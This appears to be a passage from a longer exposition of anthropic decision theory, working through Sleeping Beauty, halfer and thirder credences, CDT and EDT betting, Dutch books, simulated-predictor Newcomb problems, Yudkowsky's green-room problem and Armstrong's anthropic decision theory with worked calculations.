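Philosophers have debated the driver's two weightings, by exits passed and by trips, as a question about what to believe, mostly through the case of Sleeping Beauty, which Adam Elga made famous in 2000.

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but she can't tell the wakings apart. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

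Halfers answer 1/2. Beauty was certain to wake at least once, so they think waking gives her no news about the coin. Thirders answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads. "Thirding" and "halving" are general methods that give other fractions in other problems. Thirding weights each possible world by its prior probability times the number of wakings in it that are like the present one. Halving weights each world with at least one such waking by its prior probability alone.

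Suppose the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday. A thirder raises her credence in heads from 1/3 to 1/2. Halfers disagree about this case, as Ackermans explains in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (2026). Those who follow David Lewis conditionalise on the news. It rules out a Tuesday waking, to which they had given probability 1/4, so their credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Double halfers have a credence of 1/2 both before and after the news. They discard any possible course of events in which the agent never has its present information, and give each remaining one its ex ante probability.

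### One bet at every waking

Each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a bet that loses her $3 if the coin landed heads and wins her $2 if it landed tails. If she always accepts, she loses once on heads and wins twice on tails, so her ex ante expectation is ½ × (−3) + ½ × 4 = +$0.50, and the best strategy is to accept.

If Beauty uses CDT, she considers only the bet in front of her, because accepting it doesn't affect what she does at any other waking. A thirder expects ⅓ × (−3) + ⅔ × 2 = +$0.33 and accepts. A halfer expects ½ × (−3) + ½ × 2 = −$0.50 and refuses.

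If she uses EDT, accepting now is evidence that she also accepts at any other waking, where she has exactly the same information. Tails is then worth $4 to her. A halfer expects +$0.50 and accepts, and a thirder expects +$1.67 and accepts too. The thirder's choice is correct here, but her calculation exaggerates the value of the bet, which becomes a problem when the prize falls to $1:

| | Prize of $2 | Prize of $1 |
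|---|---|---|
| Always accepting, judged ex ante | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Thirder using CDT | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| Halfer using EDT | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Halfer using CDT | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Thirder using EDT | +1.67 | +0.33 |

Because tails brings two bets, the prize should count twice, which makes the bet worth taking at any prize above $1.50. A thirder using CDT counts it twice by giving tails twice the probability of heads, and a halfer using EDT does so by adding up the winnings from both wakings. A halfer using CDT does neither, so she counts the prize once and takes the bet only if the prize is above $3. A thirder using EDT does both, so she counts the prize four times and accepts anything above $0.75.

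The $2 bet is a version of an example in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015). In that example, Beauty chooses at each waking between a button that pays 3 on heads and one that pays 2 on tails. Switching from the heads button to the tails button is the same as taking the bet.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

Each mistaken pairing can lead Beauty into a sure loss through a set of bets, called a Dutch book, like those that the bookmaker offered the driver. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised one against halfers, which Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, sets out:

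| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| Bet at each waking | +10 | −10, twice |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A halfer using CDT considers each of these bets fair and would want them all at a slightly better price. A halfer using EDT declines the bet on waking because she expects to lose 20 on tails and win only 10 on heads.

A thirder who uses EDT avoids a guaranteed loss from Hitchcock's bets, but not from some others. She already accepts the bet with the $1 prize. If she also takes a fair bet on Sunday that wins $2.50 on heads and loses $2.50 on tails, she loses $0.50 overall however the coin lands. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of halving, likewise finds that a thirder who follows EDT accepts a guaranteed loss.

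Halfers who follow Lewis have a further problem that doesn't depend on their decision theory. Suppose Beauty takes a bet on Sunday that wins 16 on tails and loses 15 on heads. On Monday, a bookmaker tells her what day it is and offers a bet that wins 12 on heads and loses 18 on tails. With a credence of 2/3 in heads, she expects to gain 2 and accepts. Over the two bets, she loses 3 on heads and 2 on tails. A double halfer or a thirder has a credence of 1/2 in heads after learning that it is Monday, and declines the second bet. Kai Draper and Joel Pust proposed a Dutch book of this kind.

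A sure loss is evidence of a mistake only if the bookmaker has no unfair advantage. Hitchcock illustrates this with a scheme against thirders. On Sunday the bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket for 15 that pays 30 on heads. On Monday, without telling her the day, he sells her a ticket for 20 that pays 30 on tails. She loses 5 however the coin lands, but only because he knows not to offer the second ticket on Tuesday. If she knew his plan, she would infer from the offer that it was Monday, and she would decline. Hitchcock considers a scheme fair if the bookmaker could go through the experiment alongside Beauty, losing his memory whenever she does, and his own scheme against halfers meets this condition.

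### Why the successful pairings work

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, argues that causal decision theorists should favour the approach to belief that corresponds to thirding and evidential decision theorists the one that corresponds to halving. Conitzer gives the central step of the argument. Suppose world $W$ has probability $P(W)$ and contains $N_W$ wakings, and a bet offered at each of them pays $X_W$. A halfer using EDT accepts if

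$$\sum_W P(W)\,(N_W X_W)>0.$$

A thirder using CDT accepts if

$$\sum_W (P(W)\,N_W)\,X_W>0.$$

The two sums differ only in whether they multiply the payoff or the probability by the number of wakings. Briggs proves that anyone who bets in this way is safe from Dutch books. According to Conitzer, the proof tacitly assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking.

Bets are a simple case because each adds its own amount to the total. Piccione and Rubinstein proved a more general result that also covers problems where the agent's choices interact or affect how many more it will face. The result uses generalised thirding, under which the agent's credence that it is at decision point $s$ is proportional to $E[\#(s)]$, the expected number of times it will be there. Every ex ante optimal strategy is compatible with CDT and generalised thirding, meaning that an agent that expects to follow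 the strategy everywhere else never has a reason to depart from it in its current choice.

To see why, suppose the agent switches to action $a$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$ every time it reaches a certain information set. It will almost never switch twice, because the chance of that is of order $\varepsilon^2$. Its ex ante expected utility therefore changes at the rate

$$\sum_s E[\#(s)]\,\big(V(s,a)-V(s)\big),$$

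where $V(s)$ is what it can expect from point $s$ by keeping to its strategy, and $V(s,a)$ is what it can expect by taking $a$ there and keeping to the strategy afterwards. At an optimal strategy, this rate can't be positive for any action. A thirder using CDT calculates the same sum, divided by the expected number of visits to the information set, so she finds no action better than her strategy either.

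Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, restate an exact condition that Oesterheld and Conitzer published in 2022: a strategy is compatible with CDT and generalised thirding if and only if the slope of ex ante expected utility from that strategy towards each action is zero or negative. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor reached a similar conclusion about updateless decision theory in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. "SIA" stands for the self-indication assumption, another name for generalised thirding. In a memoryless Cartesian environment, the agent acts on its current observation alone.

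These theorems show that the best strategy passes the test, but not that every strategy that passes is best. Conitzer proves a stronger result for what he calls additive games, in which Beauty's actions don't affect how often she wakes or what she later knows, and the amount each action adds to her total doesn't depend on her other actions. In these games, a thirder using CDT always maximises her ex ante expected payoff. This is because her total splits into one sum for each information set, as in the umbrella problem, and thirding gives each waking the same relative weight as it has in that set's sum.

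Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects to a different assumption in the betting literature, that Beauty should maximise the expected value of her bets. The title refers to the Kelly criterion, a rule for repeated betting that maximises the long-run growth of the bettor's wealth. Suppose Beauty can stake a fraction $f$ of her money on tails, at even odds, each time she wakes. Her wealth is multiplied by $1-f$ on heads and by $(1+f)^2$ on tails, so the expected logarithm of that factor is

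$$\tfrac12\ln(1-f)+\tfrac12\cdot 2\ln(1+f),$$

which is highest at $f=1/3$. The Kelly rule tells someone with a credence of 2/3 in tails to stake exactly that fraction, while a halfer who looks at one bet at a time stakes nothing. Multiplying wealth means adding logarithms, so the game is additive once Beauty measures her success by growth. Abramowitz finds more generally that the best betting strategy is the same before the experiment and on waking, and that a thirder who follows it is safe from Dutch books, while a halfer is not.

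### Compatible strategies that are not the best

Suppose Beauty is certain to wake twice and chooses A or B each time, with the payoffs of the left-right problem: 1 for A both times, 2 for B both times, and 0 otherwise. As in that problem, "always A" is an equilibrium, so it is compatible with CDT and thirding even though "always B" is best. Choosing B with probability 1/3 each time is also compatible with them, because A and B are then worth the same to her and the slope of ex ante expected utility is zero. That strategy has an ex ante expected utility of only 2/3, the lowest of any strategy.

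Beauty goes wrong because she treats her other choice as fixed, so she never compares "always A" with "always B". No change in her beliefs would help, since she knows how many times she will wake and the payoff is the same whichever day it is.

EDT with double halving does make that comparison. If Beauty's two wakings are indistinguishable, choosing B now means choosing B at both, which gives her an expected payoff of 2. In any problem with a single information set, changing her present choice changes her whole strategy, and double halving weights each course of events by its ex ante probability. Her calculation is then the same as optimising over whole strategies, so it finds the best one.

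That guarantee no longer holds when there are several information sets. Suppose Beauty wakes in a red room on Monday and a blue room on Tuesday. Tewolde and colleagues define an equilibrium for EDT with double halving in which the agent assumes that a new choice would apply wherever it has the same information, and that it would follow its old strategy everywhere else. In the red room, Beauty therefore treats her choice in the blue room as fixed, so "always A" is stable again. The best strategy is always an equilibrium in this sense, but much worse strategies can be too.

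Beauty might instead treat her choice in the red room as evidence of what she does in the blue one. That would take her to "always B", but the same reasoning can lead her into a sure loss. In an example by Conitzer, one coin decides whether Beauty's room on Monday is white or black. Another decides whether her room on Tuesday is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. A bookmaker offers these bets:

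| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Sunday | +22 | −20 |
| Bet at each waking in a white or black room | −24 | +9, twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

The Sunday bet is worth +1, so Beauty takes it. When she wakes in a white room, three sequences of rooms remain possible: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. Each includes one waking in a white room, so halfers and thirders agree that each sequence has probability 1/3. If she uses CDT, the bet on waking is worth ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2, and she declines. If she uses EDT and thinks that she would make the same choice in white and black rooms, the bet is worth ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = +4, and she accepts. She also accepts in a black room, and is certain to lose 2 overall.

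Her mistake is to choose a rule for both colours after seeing only one of them. Waking in a white room rules out the sequence black then grey, the only one in which accepting in a black room loses money. She therefore counts the winnings from black rooms but not the losses. In UDT's terms, she updates on her observation and then chooses a policy. An agent that chose the policy without updating would include all four sequences, find that accepting on waking is worth −3, and decline.

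Beauty could avoid the loss by following Tewolde and colleagues' definition, which requires her not to treat her choice in one room as evidence about her choice in the other. Conitzer finds this implausible as a claim about evidence, because if Beauty has learned that a room's colour has no influence on the part of her brain that makes decisions, her choice in a white room is clearly evidence about her choice in a black one. The difficulty also arises without amnesia. He replaces Beauty with two psychological twins who share a bank account, one waking only in white rooms and the other only in black ones, and they lose on the same bets.

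### Newcomb's problem as a waking in two places

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A powerful predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. EDT recommends taking one box, since an agent that does so can expect to find the million. CDT recommends taking both, because the agent can't affect what is already in the opaque box, and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. An agent choosing a policy in advance, assuming the prediction will match the policy, would choose to take one box.

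But the predictor may have made its prediction by running a simulation of the agent. If the simulation is good enough, the agent can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulated one, so it has two indistinguishable decision points, as Beauty does after tails. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Cooper and colleagues work out what CDT recommends if the agent gives each possibility a credence of 1/2. Taking one box is then better by

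$$0.5\times\$1{,}000{,}000-0.5\times\$1{,}000=\$499{,}500.$$

The agent can be much less sure that it is a simulation. Any credence above 1/1,001 makes one box the better choice, provided that the simulated agent cares about what the real one will receive.

A less reliable predictor brings back the dispute between halfers and thirders. If the predictor is right only 75% of the time, taking one box is worth $750,000 ex ante and taking both is worth $251,000. We can model this predictor as tossing a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. The agent chooses once on heads and twice on tails, once in the simulation and once in reality. A thirder's credence in being the simulation is 1/3, and a halfer's is 1/4.

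If the opaque box might hold a million dollars, CDT recommends taking one box on either credence. If it might hold only $2,500, CDT's recommendation depends on the credence. Taking one box still has the higher expected payoff ex ante, $1,875 against $1,625 for taking both. With CDT, a thirder takes one box, because ⅓ × $2,500 is more than ⅔ × $1,000, but a halfer takes both, because ¼ × $2,500 is less than ¾ × $1,000.

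A predictor may not literally run simulations, and a similar agent may not be an exact copy. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the method still works if the agent acts as though it might be simulated. They describe how some other part of the world responds to the agent's policy by a "dependence function". In one of their examples, Dorothea faces a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora must decide at two wakings, with amnesia in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability $p$, she thinks Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

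$$F(p)=\tfrac16+2p^2-\tfrac43p^3.$$

Theodora would behave this way if, at each waking, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore reason as though there were six simulations and one real Dorothea, which gives her a credence of 6/7 that she is a simulation. Three strategies are then compatible with CDT: cooperating with probability 0.88 (ex ante expected utility of about 2.19), cooperating with probability 0.36 (about 1.68), and never cooperating (about 2.08). The first two are respectively the best and worst of all possible strategies.

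Cooper and colleagues introduce "generalised generalised thirding" for dependence functions that no finite number of simulations can reproduce exactly. It gives more weight to the parts of the world that respond more strongly to small changes in the agent's policy. They prove that the ex ante optimal policy remains compatible with CDT whenever every dependence function is differentiable, that is, whenever small changes in the policy have smooth effects.

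The method fails when the dependence can be discontinuous. In their counterexample, a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if the agent has any positive probability of drinking it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, and not drinking is worth 0. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy also expects the wine to be safe. If it is the real agent, drinking would gain it 1. If it is in the predictor's position, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink. Under CDT, it should therefore drink as long as it gives some credence to being the real agent.

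Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable rule for self-locating belief avoids the problem in this example. They call a rule reasonable if an agent following it gives some credence to being each exact copy of itself that exists with positive probability, and none to being in situations that have no chance of occurring. Comparing whole policies gives the right answer immediately, because any policy with some chance of drinking guarantees that the wine is poisoned.

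### Whether good decisions reveal correct beliefs

James Shaw constructed a game in 2013 that seems to count against thirding, even though thirding and CDT together fit the best strategy. Beauty wakes once on heads and four times on tails, and presses Left or Right each time. On heads, Left pays $400 and Right pays $200. On tails, she gets $200 if she presses Right every day, or if she presses Left on Monday and Right on at least one later day. Otherwise she gets $100. Shaw assumes that she can't randomise and that she believes her other choices all match each other.

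A thirder using CDT has a credence of 1/5 in heads and finds that pressing Right is $20 better, whatever she does on the other days, so she always presses Right and gets $200. A halfer presses Left and gets $250 on average.

The thirder's reasoning looks better if she can randomise. The best strategy is then to press Right about 9% of the time, which is worth $252, because occasionally pressing Right on a later day earns the extra $100 on tails. A thirder who expects to follow this strategy has no reason to deviate from it, but a halfer using CDT would switch to Left. Thirders therefore do worse in Shaw's game only because it excludes the randomised strategies for which Piccione and Rubinstein proved their theorem.

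Conitzer uses a simpler game to argue that we can learn little about belief from such results. Beauty wakes three times, and there is no coin toss for halfers and thirders to disagree about. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it every time. If she uses CDT and thinks that her other two choices match each other, Right is always $100 better, so she presses it three times and gets $100 instead of $200.

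He then adds a coin toss that leads to this game 99% of the time. In the remaining 1% of cases, Beauty gets $100 for each press of Left. If she has the correct probabilities, she still presses Right. If she reverses them and is 99% sure that she is in the rare case, she presses Left and does better on average. This doesn't make her reversed credence correct, because it only happened to offset a failure to coordinate.

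Additive games exclude that failure, and there the results favour thirding for someone who uses CDT. Conitzer counts this as some support for thirding but does not think it settles the matter. A halfer can switch to EDT, or deny that Beauty should still care about her ex ante expected payoff once she is awake. Conitzer suggests testing belief more directly by imagining a Beauty who cares only about the next few minutes and gets chocolate immediately for a correct choice. She would have no other wakings to consider, but he suspects that we can't learn much more from such a restricted case than from the original question.

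Newcomb's problem gives another reason for doubt. Theodora could run a fourth simulation at each waking and ignore its result. Dorothea's credence that she was a simulation would rise from 6/7 to 8/9, but Cooper and colleagues prove that such differences never affect which strategies are compatible with CDT. If many credences support the same choices, we can't tell from the success of those choices which credence is right.

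Philosophers were still debating the original question in 2026. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* accepts that a halfer using CDT will take losing bets, but blames CDT. It argues that CDT suits decisions whose important influences are in the past, whereas on Monday, Beauty's Tuesday decision is still in the future. A causal decision theorist can reply that the amnesia prevents Monday's choice from influencing Tuesday's, so on Monday Beauty has no more control over Tuesday's choice than over a past one.

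Ackermans instead argues without bets. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, whatever the coin does. While dreaming, she has learned nothing about the coin, so her credence in heads is 1/2, which includes some credence that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out that possibility, so her credence in heads must fall below 1/2. If, while dreaming, she also thought the two days equally likely whatever the coin did, it falls to exactly 1/3.

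A halfer might reply that a Beauty who has rational beliefs in her dreams is not in the original situation. Ackermans answers that nothing in the original story rules out dreams, and that Lewis's followers already accept every principle the argument needs. Double halfers can resist the argument more easily, because some of them use a rule that moves the excluded possibility's probability to the case where the coin landed heads and it is Monday, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Ackermans considers that rule absurd. If one result of a coin toss would kill you on any day but 1 June, and you survive the toss without knowing the date, the rule can leave you as confident in that result as you were before.

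## Which preferences the copies must share

When Beauty bets on Monday and again on Tuesday, her winnings are added together, so she has the same stake in the result at both wakings. The team game depends on this shared payoff, which even exact copies may lack. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. They would state their preference in the same words, but they could end up fighting each other in a war.

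An indexical preference refers to the agent who holds it, or to that agent's place or time, as in "that I get the money". An impartial preference is about how the world goes, regardless of who holds it, as in "that the charity gets the money". Copies that share an impartial preference rank all outcomes alike, but copies that share an indexical preference may not.

Suppose two copies sit in separate rooms, and each has a button that gives it $1 and takes $3 from the other copy. If each wants money for itself, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, since pressing leaves each $1 better off whatever the other does, but each loses $2 if both press. If each wants their combined money to be as large as possible, neither presses, because every press lowers the total by $2.

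Selfish copies may still agree on a strategy while they don't know which copy they are. Armstrong remarks that Monday's Beauty might not be willing to give up a chocolate so that Tuesday's Beauty could have three. Suppose Beauty is certain to wake on both days, has a chocolate only on Monday, and cares only about what she eats today. If she thinks the two days are equally likely, she expects 1.5 chocolates from a rule of giving up Monday's chocolate and 0.5 from a rule of keeping it. But once she learns that it is Monday, she wants to keep it. She always knew there would be a Monday, so she has learned only which day's Beauty to favour.

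Whole-strategy optimisation needs a ranking of outcomes that is the same for every copy. The utility function in Dai's formula can give copy 1's money more weight than copy 2's, but copy 2 must use the same weights.

### Eighteen green rooms or two

Even copies with impartial preferences can disagree with the plan they would have made beforehand. Yudkowsky devised a problem to show this. Someone tosses a fair coin and creates twenty copies of an agent, who wake in separate rooms. On heads, 18 rooms are green and 2 are red. On tails, 2 are green and 18 are red. The experimenter asks every copy in a green room whether to give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red one. He does so only if they all agree. The copies care about the total:

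| | Green rooms | Red rooms | Total if all in green rooms agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 18 × $1 | 2 × −$3 | +$12 |
| Tails | 2 × $1 | 18 × −$3 | −$52 |

Before the experiment, a policy of agreeing is worth ½ × 12 − ½ × 52 = −$20, so the agent wants its copies to refuse. A copy that wakes in a green room then reasons that 18 copies in 20 would see green on heads and 2 in 20 on tails, so heads is 90% likely. Agreeing now seems to be worth 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = +$5.60.

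Thirders and Lewisian halfers both reach 90%, because there are twenty copies whichever way the coin lands. Double halvers stay at 50%, because somebody is in a green room either way.

A selfish copy in a green room would agree without considering the coin, because it gains $1 on either heads or tails. Yudkowsky rules this out by assuming that the copies care about one another. He also gives a version in which nobody receives anything and the copies want only more paperclips to exist. Agreement creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. Its expected value is −1 paperclip beforehand and +0.6 to a copy in a green room, so the conflict doesn't come from selfishness.

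To locate the mistake, suppose each copy in a green room independently agrees with probability $p$. All 18 agree on heads with probability $p^{18}$, and both agree on tails with probability $p^2$, so the ex ante value is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 12\,p^{18}-\tfrac12\cdot 52\,p^2=6p^{18}-26p^2.$$

This is 0 if the copies always refuse, falls to about −21.1 at $p=0.955$, then rises to −20 if they always agree. Always refusing is the best strategy, but always agreeing is also a local optimum. The slope at $p=1$ is 108 − 52 = 56, which is $5.60 multiplied by 10, the expected number of copies in green rooms.

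So $5.60 is the correct amount for what a single copy adds by agreeing if all the others agree. A thirder who uses CDT has no reason to refuse if she expects the others to agree. If she expects them to refuse, she has no reason to agree, because in that case her answer makes no difference. A thirder who uses EDT assumes the other copies will answer as she does, so she compares $5.60 with nothing and agrees, whatever she expected before. This is the same double counting as in Beauty's bets.

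The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that a copy might divide the result by the number of copies responsible for it. Agreeing is then worth 0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = −$2, so the copy refuses. The division undoes the extra weight that the credence gave to heads, so the value is always the ex ante value divided by 10. Yudkowsky disliked the idea, and it does look odd as a principle of choice, because the same number of paperclips is lost however many copies share the blame.

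### The same problem with ordinary people

Yudkowsky took his problem as evidence against updating on one's own place among the copies. Another member of the forum, Psy-Kosh, replied that the problem did not depend on copying. In Psy-Kosh's version, twenty people meet and agree on a plan. Each then draws a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or 2 green and 18 red, and only those with green marbles vote. The numbers are the same as before, and a person who draws a green marble has ordinary evidence about the bucket.

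*Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, a LessWrong post, simplifies the case. Ten people all want to raise money for a charity. On heads, one of them, chosen at random, becomes a "decider". On tails, nine do. Each learns only his or her own status, and the deciders vote "yea" or "nay":

| | All deciders vote yea | All deciders vote nay | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, one decider | $100 | $700 | cannot happen |
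| Tails, nine deciders | $1,000 | $700 | $0 |

A plan to vote yea is worth $550 beforehand, and a plan to vote nay is worth $700. But someone who becomes a decider concludes that tails is 90% likely and calculates that yea is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910.

The 90% is hard to dispute because the evidence is ordinary. Several commenters on the post looked for the mistake in how the decider uses it. One pointed out that the decider forgets the cases in which he is not chosen. He has an even chance of being a decider. When he isn't one, heads is 90% likely, and the others' policy of voting yea raises an expected 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $190. The average of 910 and 190 is 550, the value of the plan. He can't have the $910 without the $190, because the reasoning that leads him to vote yea will lead the others to do the same when he isn't chosen.

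Another commenter changed the problem so that an outsider opens one of the ten doors at random, sees whether the person behind it is a decider, and then chooses for the whole group. The outsider should choose yea after seeing a decider and nay otherwise, which has an expected value of ½ × 910 + ½ × 700 = $805. The outsider has the same evidence and the same 90% probability as a decider in the original problem, but here acting on them raises the expected value. It doesn't do so when the deciders vote, because on heads the only person with misleading evidence is also the only voter.

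The decider can also treat the other votes as fixed. Suppose she thinks that if there are eight other deciders, they all vote yea with probability $P$ and otherwise all vote nay. Voting yea is worth $10+900P$ to her and voting nay is worth $700-630P$, so yea is better if $P$ is above about 0.45. Both unanimous votes are stable, as in the left-right problem, and updating does not affect which one the group reaches.

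One can therefore keep the 90% and still vote nay. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, another forum post, defends keeping such updates even for an agent that uses EDT. It argues that the rules for self-locating belief that produce these updates have their own justification, and that beliefs need not be adjusted to offset how a decision theory counts correlated choices. The post allows that someone might reject the rules as bad accounts of evidence, but it separates that objection from the complaint that they lead EDT into bad choices.

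### What a coupon is worth

Armstrong tries to settle such choices without any self-locating beliefs. His anthropic decision theory uses only the probabilities that an outsider would give to each possible world, together with what the copies care about. For exact copies he relies on three principles:

- Anthropic diachronic consistency: an agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its later self doesn't remember the commitment or has different preferences.
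- Irrelevant outside details: if identical agents face the same choices, consequences and probabilities in two problems, they choose alike in both, however the problems came about.
- Irrelevant inside details: if two problems have the same set-up, allow the same combinations of linked decisions and give each agent the same utility from each combination, agents who know this choose alike in both.

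Each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong asks what price $x$ she should be willing to pay, and answers from the standpoint of Sunday, when she can still commit herself. If she cares about the total, tails brings two profits of $1-x$ and heads one loss of $x$:

$$\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-x)-\tfrac12x=1-\tfrac32x.$$

She should buy at any price below £2/3. If she regards her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people and cares about their average welfare, the two profits on tails count as one:

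$$\tfrac12(1-x)-\tfrac12x=\tfrac12-x.$$

She would then pay at most £1/2. A thirder and a halfer would pay these two prices if they considered one coupon at a time, but here neither price depends on what Beauty believes when she wakes.

In a variant by Bostrom, a machine called an incubator creates one person if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, and nobody exists beforehand to make a commitment. Under Armstrong's second principle, this makes no difference, and the new people should choose as they would if an original person had existed and planned for them.

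The lower price also depends on whose welfare goes into the average. If there are $\Omega$ other people whom Beauty counts, her limit rises to

$$x=\frac{2(1+\Omega)}{4+3\Omega},$$

which is 1/2 when there are no others, about 0.65 when there are ten, and close to 2/3 when there are very many. Halfers who treat an observer as a random member of some group, called a reference class, face a similar difficulty, since their probabilities change with the choice of group. Armstrong notes the analogy. His theory moves the difficulty from belief to ethics, where someone who averages welfare already has to decide whom to include.

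### Two ways to be selfish

The commitment principle doesn't cover selfish copies, because each wants the gain for itself. Armstrong finds that their price depends on what "itself" means. He labels the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads only one of them exists, with equal chances for each, and on tails both do. These are Sleeping Beauty's utilities if they buy:

| | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
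|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | $-x$ | $-x$ |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | $0$ | $-x$ |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | $1-x$ | $1-x$ |
| Expected utility | | $\tfrac12-\tfrac34x$ | $\tfrac12-x$ |
| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 |

A physically selfish agent cares about one body, and is indifferent to a world in which that body never exists. A psychologically selfish agent cares about whoever has her mind, so if the coin lands heads and there is only one copy, she counts that copy as herself. The two attitudes coincide in ordinary life but differ here, and Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept.

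Armstrong needs the third principle to reach these prices, because it lets him match each selfish agent to an altruist with the same pattern of utilities. A causal decision theorist could object that the principle builds in EDT, since it lets an agent reason from its own decision to its copy's. Armstrong replies that even causal decision theorists would want others, including their own future copies, to follow the principle, so they could see following it as a deal. That gives them a reason to want the deal, but players in the Prisoner's Dilemma also want each other to cooperate, and under CDT each should still defect.

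### Agents who are not exact copies

For agents who are merely similar, Armstrong replaces the assumption that they choose alike with a self-confirming "linking". A linking is any restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. It is self-confirming if, when both agents believe it, they make decisions that fit it. For example, if two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma believe that they will choose alike, each sees that cooperating leads to mutual cooperation, so both cooperate and the belief is true. If they instead believe that they will choose differently, each expects to do better by defecting, so both defect and the belief is false.

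An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility on the assumption that the linking holds. In one of Armstrong's examples, each of Beauty's copies has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at an extra 5p. The copies can still assume they will decide alike if the price is below £2/3 or more than 5p above it. Between those prices, acting on that assumption would make it false, because only a copy who liked the colour would buy.

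A self-confirming linking can still be a poor one to adopt. In Dai's game, the two numbered copies must choose different letters to win. If they believe they will choose alike, both may choose A, which makes the belief true but wins them nothing. Armstrong acknowledges that several linkings may be available and that agents with different preferences may disagree about which is best. He assumes that they have an agreed way to divide the gains and leaves the negotiation aside. His theory is therefore incomplete for agents whose interests differ, though not for exact copies who care about the same total.

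### The Presumptuous Philosopher and the end of the world

Armstrong applies the theory to two puzzles about self-locating belief. In Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher, physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two universes, one with vastly more observers than the other, and are about to run an experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who is a thirder tells them the experiment is unnecessary. He reasons that he is far more likely to find himself in the universe with more observers like him, so he is almost certain that this universe is the real one.

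Suppose the small universe contains one such philosopher and the large one contains $N$, a trillion trillion. Each can take a bet that wins £1 if the universe is large and loses £$L$ if it is small. A philosopher who cares about the total expects $\tfrac12N-\tfrac12L$, so he accepts any $L$ below a trillion trillion. Armstrong finds this no stranger than other cases of maximising expected utility when the stakes are enormous, because a trillion trillion people win in the large universe. A selfish philosopher, who cares only about his own money, expects $\tfrac12-\tfrac12L$ and bets at even odds, so Armstrong finds no paradox there either.

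That last result holds only for the psychologically selfish. A physically selfish philosopher is indifferent to a small universe in which the only philosopher is someone else. If each of the $N$ philosophers was equally likely to be the one in the small universe, his expected gain is $\tfrac12-L/(2N)$, so he accepts the same extreme odds as the altruist, even though he counts only his own winnings.

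The Doomsday argument starts from a halfer's way of reasoning. If humanity has a long future, people alive today are among the very first humans, which would be a surprising position for a randomly selected human to occupy. The argument concludes that extinction is probably nearer than other evidence suggests. Armstrong looks for a decision that would express this fear. Event X has probability $p$ and would ensure humanity's survival, bringing the number of humans who ever live to $\Omega$. Otherwise the number stops at $\omega$, which is smaller. Event Y has the same probability and is independent of X. An agent that cares about average welfare chooses between a coupon that pays £1 on X and one that pays £1 on Y:

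$$\text{X coupon: }\frac{p}{\Omega},\qquad \text{Y coupon: }p\left[\frac{p}{\Omega}+\frac{1-p}{\omega}\right].$$

The second is always larger. If $p$ is 1/2 and survival would multiply the number of humans by ten, the Y coupon is worth 5.5 times as much to her. She gives both events the same probability, so she isn't betting on doom. She prefers Y because it may pay in a world with fewer people, where £1 raises the average more. Someone who cares about the total is indifferent between the coupons.

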